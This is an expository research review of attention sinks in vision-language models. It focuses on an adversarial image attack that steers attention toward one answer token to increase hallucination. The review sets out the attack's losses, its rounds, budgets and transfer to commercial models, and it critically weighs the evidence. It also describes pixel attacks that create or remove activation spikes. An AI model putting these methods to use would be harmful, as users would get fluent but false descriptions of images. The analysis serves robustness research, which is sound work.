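Sink tokens often have massive activations, a few hidden-state values that are far larger than the rest. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern in text-only models. Within the first few layers, the vector of the first token or of an early delimiter acquires values thousands of times above the typical magnitude, always in the same few dimensions. These values last until the final layers and appear regardless of the text. In Llama 2, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, they appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, according to *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

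The large values come from a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Its weights strongly amplify any input vector that points in one particular direction. The first token can attend only to itself, which pushes its vector in that direction. The resulting values can then act as a constant added to the first token's attention scores, so later tokens attend to it regardless of its meaning.

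A sink can also form without a massive activation. In some models, Ngnawé and colleagues found attention sinks among the visual tokens even though no visual token had extreme values.

### Three places for a sink

Papers use the term "attention sink" for tokens in quite different parts of the sequence:

| Place | Typical tokens | What determines the position |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | The marker that opens the sequence, or an early delimiter | Being early; the content hardly matters |
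| Visual tokens | Patches of background | The picture, but not the question after it |
| The answer | Punctuation, articles and other words with little meaning | What the model has written so far |

A question that comes after the picture can't influence the visual tokens. Kang and colleagues show that in LLaVA-1.5, the same irrelevant patches therefore attract attention whether the model is processing "knife" or "cup".

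This behavior varies by layer. *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention in the early and final layers falls on nearly the same parts of the image for every prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) finds sinks in most layers but attention to the relevant object only in certain ones. An attention map from a single layer can therefore give a false impression of which visual information the model used.

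Some visual sinks form in the vision encoder, before the language model processes the image. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) distinguishes these from sinks that form inside the language model. It trains separate projections for the encoder's sinks and for ordinary visual tokens, so that the language model can make better use of the sinks. If this works, at least some of the encoder's sinks contain useful information about the image.

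Visual sinks also depend on the sink at the start of the text. Ngnawé and colleagues blocked visual tokens that were about to develop massive activations from attending to that sink. In nine of ten models, this prevented the massive activation on 75% to 100% of images.

### What happens when visual sinks lose their attention

Kang and colleagues identified visual sinks by their extreme values. For a token with vector x of length D, they computed

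$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\sum_k x_k^2}}$$

where S is the set of known places for massive activations, and counted the token as a sink if the result was at least 20. In one example, the value was 5.8 for a visual token that was relevant to the question and above 50 for both an irrelevant one and the marker that opens the text.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks. Performance hardly changed, whereas hiding the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered it significantly. Because they changed the sinks themselves, this is causal evidence that the model doesn't need the content of these tokens. The experiment also counts against the idea that visual sinks feed misleading content into the answer, since hiding them should then have improved performance.

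Sinks could still do harm by taking attention away from the rest of the picture. To recover that attention, Kang and colleagues built VAR (visual attention redistribution), which needs no training. VAR first selects heads that deal with the image. Visual tokens must receive at least 20% of a head's attention, and in the hallucination tests at least half of that had to go to visual tokens other than sinks. Within these heads, VAR takes 60% of the attention away from the sinks and gives it to the ordinary visual tokens, in proportion to what they already receive:

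$$a_{ij} \leftarrow a_{ij} + \Omega \cdot \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in V} a_{ik}}, \qquad \Omega = 0.6 \sum_{k \in \text{sinks}} a_{ik}$$

Here V is the set of ordinary visual tokens. Suppose a head puts 70% of its attention on the opening marker, 20% on ordinary visual tokens and 10% on other text. VAR moves 42 percentage points from the marker to the ordinary visual tokens, which leaves the marker with 28% and the ordinary visual tokens with 62%, about three times their original share.

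The effect on hallucination was mostly small. On CHAIR, a common measure that checks captions against a list of 80 object types, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 43.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 30.5% to 30.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B. On another benchmark, MMHal, the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell more, from 51.0% to 45.1%. But MMHal's quality score rose from about 2.4 to more than 4 for all six models, including those whose hallucination rate fell by less than two points, and it's hard to see how both sets of numbers can be right.

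Even if the gains are real, they don't show that visual sinks were the problem. VAR also takes attention from text sinks, and extra attention to the image may help regardless of which tokens it is taken from. Kang and colleagues also tried applying VAR to all heads instead of only selected ones. The model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. Many heads apparently depend on their sinks, or fail when given visual information they normally don't use.

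Kang and colleagues' test for sinks is also open to some doubt. When Ngnawé and colleagues applied the same threshold, 20, to 25 vision-language models, it marked 83% to 100% of the visual tokens as sinks in 21 of them, so the test does not pick out exceptional tokens in those models.

### A study in which more sinks mean less hallucination

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, re-ran VAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With VAR, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.2% to 14.5%. They were comparing VAR with their own method, so they weren't neutral, but their result is a reason not to rely on VAR's small gains.

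In their own results, more visual sinks in the first two layers of several models go with fewer hallucinations. This seems to contradict the link between sinks and hallucination, but the explanation lies mainly in how they define a sink. They count a visual token as a sink if its average attention exceeds 0.0015 (or 0.002 in their best setting), and they call a head "dense" if at least 15% of the 576 visual tokens qualify. But attention spread evenly over 576 tokens would give each of them 1/576, or about 0.0017. A dense head therefore attends to much of the picture, and many of its "sinks" may receive roughly average attention, so they wouldn't be sinks by Su and colleagues' definition.

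The first evidence is a correlation. Zhang, Quan and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 5,000 photographs and found fewer dense heads when the model produced hallucinated tokens than when it produced accurate ones. Position in the caption could explain some of this. Attention has to cover more text late in a caption, which may leave fewer dense heads. If hallucinations are also more common there, they will be correlated with fewer dense heads even if neither affects the other.

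They then applied EVAS, a method that copies the attention map of the densest head in an early layer onto all the other heads in that layer. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.0% to 36.4% on LLaVA-1.5, from 45.8% to 32.4% on InternVL and from 25.0% to 23.1% on Qwen2-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, the captions still mentioned about 75% of the objects in the image, so the model didn't improve simply by saying less. The effect was much smaller when they applied EVAS to the third layer.

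So changing attention in the first two layers can reduce hallucination, at least on these models from 2023 and 2024. The benefit seems to come from attending to more of the image. But EVAS overwrites 31 of 32 heads in a layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which changes too much to isolate the effect of any particular sink.

### Creating and removing massive activations

Ngnawé and colleagues made a more precise change. They altered the picture very slightly to create and remove massive activations in visual tokens, which they call visual spikes. They counted an activation as a spike if its magnitude was at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. They excluded tokens that already had such values when they came from the encoder and projector.

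By this standard, 10 of the 25 models had visual spikes, on 1.7% to 100% of the 300 photographs depending on the model. The ten were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, three sizes of Qwen3-VL, four sizes of InternVL3.5, Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B. LLaVA-1.5 is not among these models, which are all newer.

In most of these models, a spike nearly always came with a sink. Ngnawé and colleagues counted a visual token as a sink if it received at least 30% of the attention from the following text to the image. Across nine of the ten models, a sink appeared in about 97% of runs with a spike and in less than 1% of runs without one. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, a sink appeared in only 24% to 34% of runs with a spike.

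To create a spike, they first computed from the weights the direction t that the responsible feed-forward block amplifies. They then searched for a change δ to the pixels that maximises

$$\operatorname{smax}_i \cos\big(h_i(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \frac{1}{1000}\min\big\{\operatorname{smax}_i v_i(x+\delta),\ 2000\big\}$$

where smax is a smooth version of the maximum, h_i is the vector of visual token i as it enters the block and v_i is its value in the spike's place afterwards. The first term turns some token towards the direction t, and the second rewards the large value that results. To remove a spike, they minimised the same expression. The model's answer doesn't appear in it at all, so any effect on the answer is a side effect.

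A budget of 1/255, half the smallest that Wang and colleagues used, was usually enough. In eight models, some photographs had no spike before the attack, and the attack created one on 53% to 100% of those photographs. It removed existing spikes on 95% to 100% of images in nine models, and Molmo2-8B needed a budget of 8/255 to reach 98%.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested the answers on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. A wrong "yes" is an object hallucination. They also tried six ordinary corruptions, such as noise and increased brightness, and an edit inside the model that prevents spikes without touching the picture:

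| Change | Effect on spikes | Yes/no answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the pixels | Creates or removes them | 93% to 100% |
| Ordinary corruption | 3,152 created, 476 removed | 73.5% to 96.5% |
| Edit inside the model | Prevents most or all of them | 1,599 of 1,600 in eight models |

If visual spikes were a major cause of object hallucination, creating or removing them should have changed many of these answers. Instead, ordinary corruptions tended to change more answers than the targeted attack did. Visible damage to the picture probably affects the answer directly and also causes the spikes.

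The edit inside the model is the cleanest test because the picture stays the same. Just before the feed-forward block, it removes the part of each visual token's vector that points in the direction t:

$$h_i' = h_i - (t \cdot h_i)\, t$$

This eliminated spikes on unaltered images in six of the ten models and reduced them by 45% to 81% in the other four. In eight models, accuracy on open questions changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and CIDEr, a measure of a caption's overlap with reference captions, changed by at most 0.010.

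Pixtral-12B and Molmo2-8B reacted differently. Only 13% of Pixtral's captions and 53% of Molmo2's stayed the same, compared with 63% and 88% when the researchers removed a random direction instead. Pixtral's answers also improved by 2.6 percentage points on open questions and by 0.158 on CIDEr. Its spikes may therefore do some harm, although the edit could also have removed something else. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open what the spikes do.

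The evidence on captions is weaker than the evidence on yes/no questions. Under the pixel attack, CIDEr changed by −0.10 to +0.11, depending on the model, and accuracy on open questions changed by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points. CIDEr compares wording and doesn't count invented objects, so a long caption could contain an extra bench or dog without much effect on the score. Wang and colleagues want to produce this kind of error.

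### Sinks in the answer

Wang and colleagues' attack depends on sinks in the answer, and the experiments on visual sinks don't settle whether sinks in the answer cause hallucination. *OPERA* (2023) had already linked them to hallucination. It found that hallucinations often occur alongside a column in the attention map, which means that later tokens attend strongly to one token in the answer. It proposes that this token summarizes what came before, and that the model relies too much on the summary and neglects the picture.

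OPERA is also a decoding method that avoids such columns. A column becomes visible only after the model has written several more tokens, and by then the hallucination may already be in the text. OPERA therefore uses beam search. It examines the attention weights among the most recent tokens of each candidate answer, taking the strongest weight across all heads, and lowers the candidate's score if a column appears. These penalties accumulate, so a candidate that looked good early on can still lose. If a column persists, OPERA returns to the token where the column started and chooses a different next token.

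When Zhang, Quan and colleagues ran OPERA on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 47.0%. Even a larger drop wouldn't prove that columns cause hallucination, because OPERA changes which words the model picks, not how it attends to a given text. Avoiding passages with columns would help just as much if columns were only a symptom of a passage going wrong.

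Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of these sinks in the training data. GPT-4 wrote many of its long reference answers. For the widely used LLaVA-Instruct-150k dataset, GPT-4 received captions and object positions but not the images. The answers often start by describing the image and then move on to comments less closely tied to it. One describes a classroom full of children with laptops and ends with a remark about a modern, technology-filled learning environment. Another explains that zebras are in a zoo and then discusses what zoos are for.

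Wang and colleagues measured this drift with CLIPScore, which compares the features of an image with those of a sentence. The score dropped significantly after the first few sentences in LLaVA-Instruct-150k and a second dataset, ALLaVA-4V. Captions by InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar drop under greedy search, beam search and nucleus sampling. Wang and colleagues then located the sinks in the models' captions by looking for columns in the attention maps. On average, the text after a sink had a clearly lower CLIPScore than the text before it.

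One proposed explanation is that models have learned to describe first and speculate afterwards, and that a sink marks the change. The sink token collects information from the picture and the instruction, and later tokens use it as a summary. But one token can't hold everything, and training on loosely related text may teach the model to store the wrong things there. The model then relies on a poor summary when it generates later sentences, and introduces objects that aren't in the picture.

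Wang and colleagues present the central steps of this account as hypothesis and speculation, and the measurements fit simpler explanations too. If relevance declines throughout a caption, the text after almost any point in the middle will score lower than the text before it. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with ordinary full stops at the same positions, which would be useful here. CLIPScore also measures relevance, not truth, so a sentence about a park's relaxed atmosphere may score low without being false.

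They also report the pattern in MiniGPT-4 and conclude that the problem is widespread in instruction training. But they couldn't examine MiniGPT-4's training data, so they can't tell whether the model learned the pattern from answers that drift or developed it for another reason.

In LLaVA-1.5, up to 73.5% of the sink tokens were punctuation, articles or other words with little content. Such tokens are common in ordinary text. In "A dog lies on the sofa.", they make up four of the seven tokens, counting the full stop. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of all caption tokens are of this kind, so it isn't clear how unusual the sinks are.

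The second observation is about hidden states. Wang and colleagues averaged the middle-layer vectors of all input tokens, both visual and text, and measured how closely each token in the answer resembled this average. Sink tokens resembled it much more than other tokens, which they take as evidence that sinks collect global information. Massive activations could also explain the resemblance, because extreme values can dominate measures of similarity, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. If the average input and the sink tokens both have large values in the same few dimensions, they will look alike even if the sink contains no summary of the image. Repeating the comparison without those dimensions would help distinguish the two explanations.

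The most systematic evidence for a link comes from models that process only text. Binkowski and colleagues tried to detect hallucinated answers from sinks alone. Their method, SinkProbe, gives each token i in a sequence of length T a score for the average attention that it receives:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}$$

For every head in every layer, SinkProbe keeps the few highest scores and passes them to a simple classifier (logistic regression). The tests covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven sets of factual questions and maths problems. Another language model judged which answers were wrong, and people checked some of them by hand.

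They measured performance by the probability that the classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is chance. SinkProbe scored between 0.757 and 0.896 and beat six other attention-based methods in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Most of its leads were around 1%, often smaller than the variation between test runs. But Binkowski and colleagues show that several of the other methods also partly measure sinks, so sinks do help detect hallucinations, even if SinkProbe is only slightly better than the other methods.

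The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, usually at the start. This sink alone gave a strong signal, but adding the next few sinks improved detection. These were more often in the answer, especially for maths problems. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with unusually large value vectors, although not in every layer. When a sink's value vector is tiny, a head that attends mostly to it outputs almost nothing, whereas a large value vector adds the same content to many later tokens. This could explain how some sinks contribute to errors while others are harmless.

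In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals*, Binkowski and colleagues call SinkProbe's signal correlational and say that it doesn't establish sinks as a cause of hallucination. A lay summary of the paper on the conference's website goes further and describes attention as getting trapped on certain words right before a model hallucinates. SinkProbe can't show that order, because its scores average the attention from all later tokens, including those written after an error. To test whether sinks cause hallucination, researchers would have to create or remove a sink in the answer while keeping the picture and the preceding words the same. None of OPERA, SinkProbe or Wang and colleagues' analysis does this.

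## How does an altered image use attention sinks to increase hallucination?

The attack by Wang and colleagues alters an image so that the later words of an answer attend strongly to one earlier word. The loss contains no false sentence for the model to repeat, and it doesn't measure whether the answer is wrong.

The attacker therefore needs only a picture, an instruction and the weights of a surrogate model, and doesn't have to know what the picture shows. But the attacker can't choose the errors, as a BadToken attacker could by making the model call a red traffic light green. This attack might make the model call a man a woman, or add bread and carrots to its description of a bowl of banana slices.

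### One round of the attack

The attack runs for 30 rounds, and in each one the surrogate model first writes a complete answer to the current version of the picture. Wang and colleagues then look for the token in that answer that is most likely to become a sink. They take the vectors from one layer, average those of all the input tokens (N visual tokens and M text tokens), and pick the answer token that most resembles the average:

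$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=0}^{N+M-1} h_i, \qquad \mathrm{idx} = \arg\max_{i \,\ge\, N+M} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

This rule comes from their observation that sinks in ordinary answers resemble the average input more than other tokens do. It doesn't use attention weights, so the chosen token may not be a sink yet.

Next, they compute the gradient, which is how a small change to each pixel value would affect the two losses described below, and adjust the picture accordingly. They have to hold the answer fixed for this step, because a choice between words can't change by a tiny amount. The gradient therefore shows how to change the pixels so that the same words attend more to the chosen token. In the next round the model writes a new answer, which may differ, and the search for a token starts again. According to Wang and colleagues, the sentences change slowly enough that the search settles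 on the same token for several rounds. They regenerate the answer because they want a picture that encourages sinks in general, and a change fitted to one position in one answer could fail as soon as the wording shifted.

The paper describes the layer as a middle one, but its implementation uses the second-to-last layer of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 and the third-to-last of MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. By then the model has almost finished computing its next word, so a sink in that layer can have little influence on it. However, the altered pixels also affect every earlier layer, and some of the effect on the answer may arise there.

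### The two losses

The attention loss rewards a bright column in the attention map. Let $a_{u,\mathrm{idx}}$ be the share of its attention that token u gives to the chosen token, and T the length of the whole sequence. Wang and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss over the tokens from the chosen one onwards. Written as an average, it is

$$L_{attn} = -\frac{1}{T-\mathrm{idx}}\sum_{u=\mathrm{idx}}^{T-1} \log a_{u,\mathrm{idx}}$$

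Suppose three tokens give the chosen token 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06 of their attention. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 3.22 and 2.81, so the mean loss is about 3.0. If the attack raises these shares to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the negative logarithms become 0.69, 0.92 and 0.51, and the mean loss falls to about 0.7.

Raising the chosen token's share of attention from 0.05 to 0.5 requires its score to increase by about 2.9, if the other scores stay the same. Each visual token then keeps about 53% of the attention it had before.

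This formula uses a single attention map for the layer, but a real layer has many heads. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they average the heads or take the strongest, as OPERA does. A column is easier to create in one head than in all of them, but it probably affects the answer less.

The embedding loss makes the chosen token resemble the average input more closely, up to a limit σ:

$$L_{emb} = \max\big(0,\ \sigma - \cos(h_{\mathrm{idx}}, \bar h)\big)$$

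This is a hinge loss. With an illustrative limit of 0.6, a similarity of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.2, and a similarity of 0.55 gives 0.05. At 0.6 and above, the loss and its gradient are zero, so this term no longer raises the similarity.

Wang and colleagues stop at partial similarity because, in their account, later sentences go wrong when they rely on an incomplete summary. If the token held a complete summary, it could be a good basis for the rest of the answer.

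The hinge controls only the degree of similarity. It can't determine which information is missing, or whether what remains is misleading. It also doesn't keep the similarity below σ, since a value of 0.9 gives zero loss too. Because the attack picks the most similar token, that token's similarity may already exceed σ at the start, and then the embedding loss has no effect. Wang and colleagues set σ for each model after observing its natural sinks, but they don't report the values.

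The complete problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ L_{attn} + \alpha L_{emb} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_p| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } p$$

where δ is the perturbation and α = 1. They chose α after an ablation study, which they mention but don't print. There are therefore no published results for either loss on its own.

### Keeping the change small

The limit ε has to apply to the perturbation. The printed algorithm instead clips the altered image itself to the range from −ε to ε. Taken literally, with a budget of 8/255, this would reduce a pixel value of 200 to 8 and turn the picture almost black. The intended step must be

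$$x_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow x + \mathrm{clip}(x_{\text{adv}} - x,\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$$

This measures the change from the original picture x, cuts it back to the limit and adds it to x again.

The attack updates the image in unusually large steps. Wang and colleagues give the step size as 5, presumably meaning 5/255. With a budget of 2/255, the first step already moves nearly every pixel value to the limit, and any later step that reverses direction moves it to the opposite limit. Ngnawé and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the budget in their attack on massive activations. Smaller steps might make the sink attack stronger, so the results below may understate how well the method can work.

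### What happens to an answer

Wang and colleagues show several rounds of LLaVA-1.5's captions for a photograph of a man at breakfast. In round 1, the sink was the word "items", and the caption mentioned a man with a bowl of cereal and a cup that wasn't there. In round 3 the sink was "is", and in round 10 it was "hand", at the end of a false statement that the man held a bowl in his hand. By round 18, the sink was a full stop and the caption described the man as a woman. They note that the sink moved from a word with concrete meaning to a punctuation mark, which fits their analysis of natural sinks, although this is a single example.

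The attack also changed the content of finished captions. InstructBLIP's caption placed a leaping dog in a swimming pool before the attack and in a stadium with a large audience afterwards. LLaVA-1.5 added a city around a clock tower and a person at its base, and MiniGPT-4 added people in the background of a picture of a girl surfing. The new captions are fluent and would be hard to doubt without seeing the picture.

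### How GPT-4 counted the errors

The captioning tests used HalluBench, a set of photographs with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. The models received the instruction "Please describe this image in detail", and GPT-4 compared each sentence of the answer with the annotations. Wang and colleagues used these comparisons to compute the hallucinated sentence ratio and the hallucinated word ratio, the average percentages of an answer's sentences and words that count as hallucinated. They preferred these measures to CHAIR, which ignores attributes and relations.

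GPT-4 saw the annotations but not the picture. Its instructions were to watch especially for claims that something exists when the descriptions don't mention it. A caption that correctly mentions a tree can therefore count as a hallucination if the annotators left the tree out. This probably explains part of the high rates on unaltered images, where GPT-4 marked between 53% and 63% of sentences as hallucinated under beam search.

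The word ratio also overstates how many words are wrong. On clean images, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 25.3 words per sentence but 29.5 hallucinated words per hallucinated sentence. The other three open models also had slightly more hallucinated words per hallucinated sentence than words per average sentence. This is possible only if the count includes practically every word of a sentence marked as hallucinated, including the correct ones. The figure of up to 75.7% hallucinated words that Wang and colleagues report therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the words were wrong. The same model already had a ratio of 71.7% on clean images.

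Two human experts checked four sets of answers, from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 with greedy search, on clean images and on images altered within a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Judge | Clean | Altered | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Experts | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4 | 54.4% | 57.4% | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Experts | 42.4% | 47.6% | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4 | 45.2% | 53.0% | 7.9 |

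The experts also found more hallucinated sentences after the attack, so the rise isn't just a result of how GPT-4 judges sentences. For LLaVA-1.5, however, the experts' increase was about a third smaller than GPT-4's. They also marked fewer sentences overall, which Wang and colleagues attribute to gaps in the annotations. The comparison covers only averages, not how often GPT-4 and the experts marked the same sentence or how often the two experts agreed with each other.

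### Results on the surrogate itself

When each model described the images computed on it, with beam search, the hallucinated sentence ratio changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | +2.0 | +5.5 | +3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | +0.6 | +2.7 | +5.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.5 |
| Shikra | 53.0% | +3.1 | +4.9 | +3.4 |

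The attack's best results are increases of 4.9 to 6.5 points, each of which adds about one hallucinated sentence for every four or five captions. A user who received a single caption would be unlikely to notice the attack, but that caption would usually contain about as many false sentences as it would have without the attack.

For LLaVA-1.5, the attack lowered the number of hallucinated words only with beam search, and their share could still rise. Captions of clean images averaged 116.2 words, of which 79.1 counted as hallucinated. At a budget of 5/255, these averages fell to 108.0 and 74.9. Because the total fell more, the ratio of hallucinated words rose from 71.7% to 75.7%. At 2/255, the ratio also fell, by 3.5 points. With greedy search, caption length hardly changed, and at 8/255 the number of hallucinated words rose from 42.8 to 50.2.

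The attack was often stronger with the other decoding rules. The best rises in the sentence ratio were 3.7 to 10.3 points with greedy search and 6.9 to 8.7 points with nucleus sampling. But the decoding rule made a bigger difference than the attack. On clean images, 45.2% of LLaVA's sentences were hallucinated with greedy search and 59.6% with beam search, a gap of more than 14 points, which is larger than any rise Wang and colleagues report for a white-box attack on an undefended model.

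The paper also claims that the answers keep their quality. GPT-4 rated the captions, and GPT-2, a small language model, measured how predictable the text was. Both measures suggest that the altered images didn't make the writing noticeably worse. But GPT-4 rated only grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, and it didn't see the picture. The scores are good evidence that the answers are fluent, which the attacker needs to avoid suspicion, but they don't support the further claim that the answers remain useful and semantically accurate.

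### Transfer to other open models

Each model also described the images computed on the other three. These are the changes in the sentence ratio for every combination, again with beam search:

| Computed on | Shown to InstructBLIP | Shown to MiniGPT-4 | Shown to LLaVA-1.5 | Shown to Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | +5.5 | +3.7 | −0.2 | +3.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +6.1 | +6.5 | +1.2 | +5.9 |
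| LLaVA-1.5 | +2.5 | +2.7 | +2.7 | +10.9 |
| Shikra | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.2 | +3.4 |

The budgets vary. The results on each model's own images match those for a budget of 5/255 on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and 8/255 on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra.

The largest rise, 10.9 points, occurred when Shikra described images computed on LLaVA-1.5. The word ratio rose by 12.7 points. Wang and colleagues stress in their abstract that the attack's images are "highly transferable", and both of their headline numbers come from this pair. The large rise doesn't seem to be an accident, since the same pair gave 10.7 points with greedy search and 9.6 with nucleus sampling. But the average across the twelve transfers in the table is only 4.0 points, and the ratio fell slightly when LLaVA-1.5 was shown InstructBLIP's images.

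The attack transfers much better between models with the same vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra both use a version of CLIP, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use EVA. Averaged over all three decoding rules, the sentence ratio rose by 6.8 points when the surrogate and target had the same encoder and by 3.0 points when they didn't. Wang and colleagues also notice this and attribute it to similar hidden states and disturbed attention. But the altered image may simply damage the encoder's features, which would affect any model with that encoder.

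### Short questions and commercial models

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose questions require both the picture and general knowledge. An answer receives full marks if at least three of five people gave exactly that answer. At a budget of 8/255, the surrogate's own accuracy fell by 6.7 points for InstructBLIP, 7.7 for LLaVA-1.5, 6.7 for MiniGPT-4 and 2.0 for Shikra. The largest fall in the test, 9.0 points, occurred when InstructBLIP was shown images altered using MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate.

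The test almost certainly had 100 questions, because each question is worth zero, one third, two thirds or one mark, and all these accuracies are multiples of a third of a percentage point. A fall of 7.7 points would then equal fewer than eight complete answers. Accuracy rose in 7 of the 36 transfer tests, by up to 3.0 points. Wang and colleagues suspect the manually labelled answers are the cause, but with so few questions, chance alone could easily produce such changes. A wrong answer in this benchmark also isn't necessarily a hallucination, because the model may see the picture correctly but lack the knowledge to answer.

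The tests on commercial models used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller versions of the models named in the abstract. The hallucinated word ratio rose by 3.4 points in one case and 5.3 in the other, and accuracy on questions also fell. Human experts found that the commercial models mostly confused attributes or relations, while the open models more often invented content.

These results show at most a modest effect on the two commercial systems. Wang and colleagues don't report a noise baseline for these systems, and on InstructBLIP, random noise alone raised the same ratio by 5.3 points in one case. So we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the attack.

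### More than random noise?

For the captioning tests, Wang and colleagues give neither the number of images nor any measure of uncertainty. Their noise baseline partly makes up for this. They added random Gaussian noise of the same nominal size to the pictures and repeated the measurements on the four open models. These are the average changes in the sentence ratio over all four models and all three decoding rules:

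| Budget | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| 5/255 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | +6.2 | −1.4 |

The attack increases hallucination on these four models. It raised the ratio in all 36 combinations of model, decoding rule and budget, and on average the rise grew with the budget. Noise did not have this effect. The 36 results aren't independent, since they share models and photographs, but together they are much stronger evidence than any single result.

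The noise results also indicate how much a ratio can change without an attack. They range from −5.0 to +5.2 points, and about two thirds lie within roughly two points of the average, so differences of two or three points between individual results mean little.

Noise raised the sentence ratio most on MiniGPT-4 with beam search, where noise of 2/255 added 5.2 points, almost as much as the attack's best result of 6.5. Wang and colleagues compare each noise level with the best of the attack's three budgets, which favours the attack. At the same budget of 2/255, the attack added only 3.3 points, and at 5/255 the two were practically equal. With greedy search and nucleus sampling, the attack raised MiniGPT-4's ratio more than noise did at every budget.

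### Does the sink do the work?

Random noise is an easy baseline to beat because most random changes barely affect the encoder, while an attack follows the gradient to the changes that affect the model most. Almost any optimised change could make the image harder to interpret, and a model that can't interpret the image well has to rely more on patterns it learned from text. The attack may therefore increase hallucination by degrading the model's visual information, and the sink may be a by-product.

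Wang and colleagues don't report how many sinks the answers contained before and after the attack, or how much attention those sinks received. They show attention maps with clear columns for a few examples, but models also form sinks on clean images. Without before-and-after measurements, we don't know whether the attack produced more or stronger sinks, let alone whether those sinks explain the errors.

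Some of the reported results are hard to explain by sinks. For the breakfast photograph, the sink in round 18 is a full stop, but the first error, "woman", is the fifth word of the caption. The model wrote that word before any full stop, so attention to the full stop can't have caused the error. In round 10, the sink "hand" likewise comes at the end of the false statement. The altered picture must have caused these errors in some other way.

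A test that cut answers short also suggests that the attack doesn't work only through sinks. Wang and colleagues detected sinks while InstructBLIP was writing and stopped each answer before the first one. If the attack worked only through sinks, the remaining text should have been no worse than the same part of a clean answer. But its hallucinated word ratio was 70.0% on images altered by at most 8/255, compared with 52.6% on clean images. For MiniGPT-4, the figures were 59.9% and 53.7%. The shortened answers were about equally long with and without the attack, which suggests that the attack didn't make the first sink appear earlier.

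For complete answers with the same decoding rule, InstructBLIP's ratio rose by less than one point at that budget. A rough calculation from the averages shows how both results can be true. In clean answers, about 96% of the words after the cut counted as hallucinated, so there was almost no room for more. In attacked answers, the share after the cut was about 85%. The attack apparently moved errors forward into the part of the answer that comes before the sink. (This assumes that the detector found all the sinks, including the ones that the attack had created.)

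The OK-VQA questions raise a similar problem. A reply usually has to be only a word or two long to match a human answer exactly, so it contains hardly any later tokens that could attend to a sink. Yet accuracy fell on all four models at 8/255. The attack also still worked when the models used OPERA, which avoids answers that produce columns in the attention map.

Sinks could still contribute to hallucination in longer answers. *SAGE* reports that 88.4% of natural hallucination errors occur within five tokens after a sink. This figure alone is weak evidence, since many correct words also come shortly after a comma or full stop. But if the attack works through sinks, the errors it adds should appear shortly after them, and Wang and colleagues could have measured this from the captions they had.

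The most useful comparison would be with an attack that doesn't target sinks. It would alter the same photographs with the same perturbation budget and number of steps, but its loss would push the encoder's features away from those of the original picture. GPT-4 would then judge both sets of captions. If the sink attack caused clearly more hallucination for the same damage to the features, the sink loss would be contributing to the effect. If both attacks caused the same amount of hallucination, general disturbance would be enough to explain the results.

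The missing comparison could use existing methods and would take little compute. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search* (2025) tests models for hallucination on images altered by an untargeted attack that disturbs only the vision encoders of several surrogate models. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also uses gradients from the vision encoder alone, and it needs far less memory and time than an attack that computes gradients through the whole model.

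Even clearly outperforming such an attack wouldn't prove that the sink causes the extra hallucination, because the sink loss might just disturb the image more effectively. To rule this out, researchers would have to block attention to the sink while keeping the altered image and the earlier words the same, then compare the effect with that of blocking attention to an ordinary token.

### Newer models

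No published work seems to have repeated the attack on models from 2025 or 2026. The survey by Su and colleagues lists it among the ways to exploit sinks, and Ngnawé and colleagues describe it as related work, but neither group re-ran it. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) tests a different attack on attention, using models including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-2.5. It compares that attack with three other methods, but not with the sink attack.

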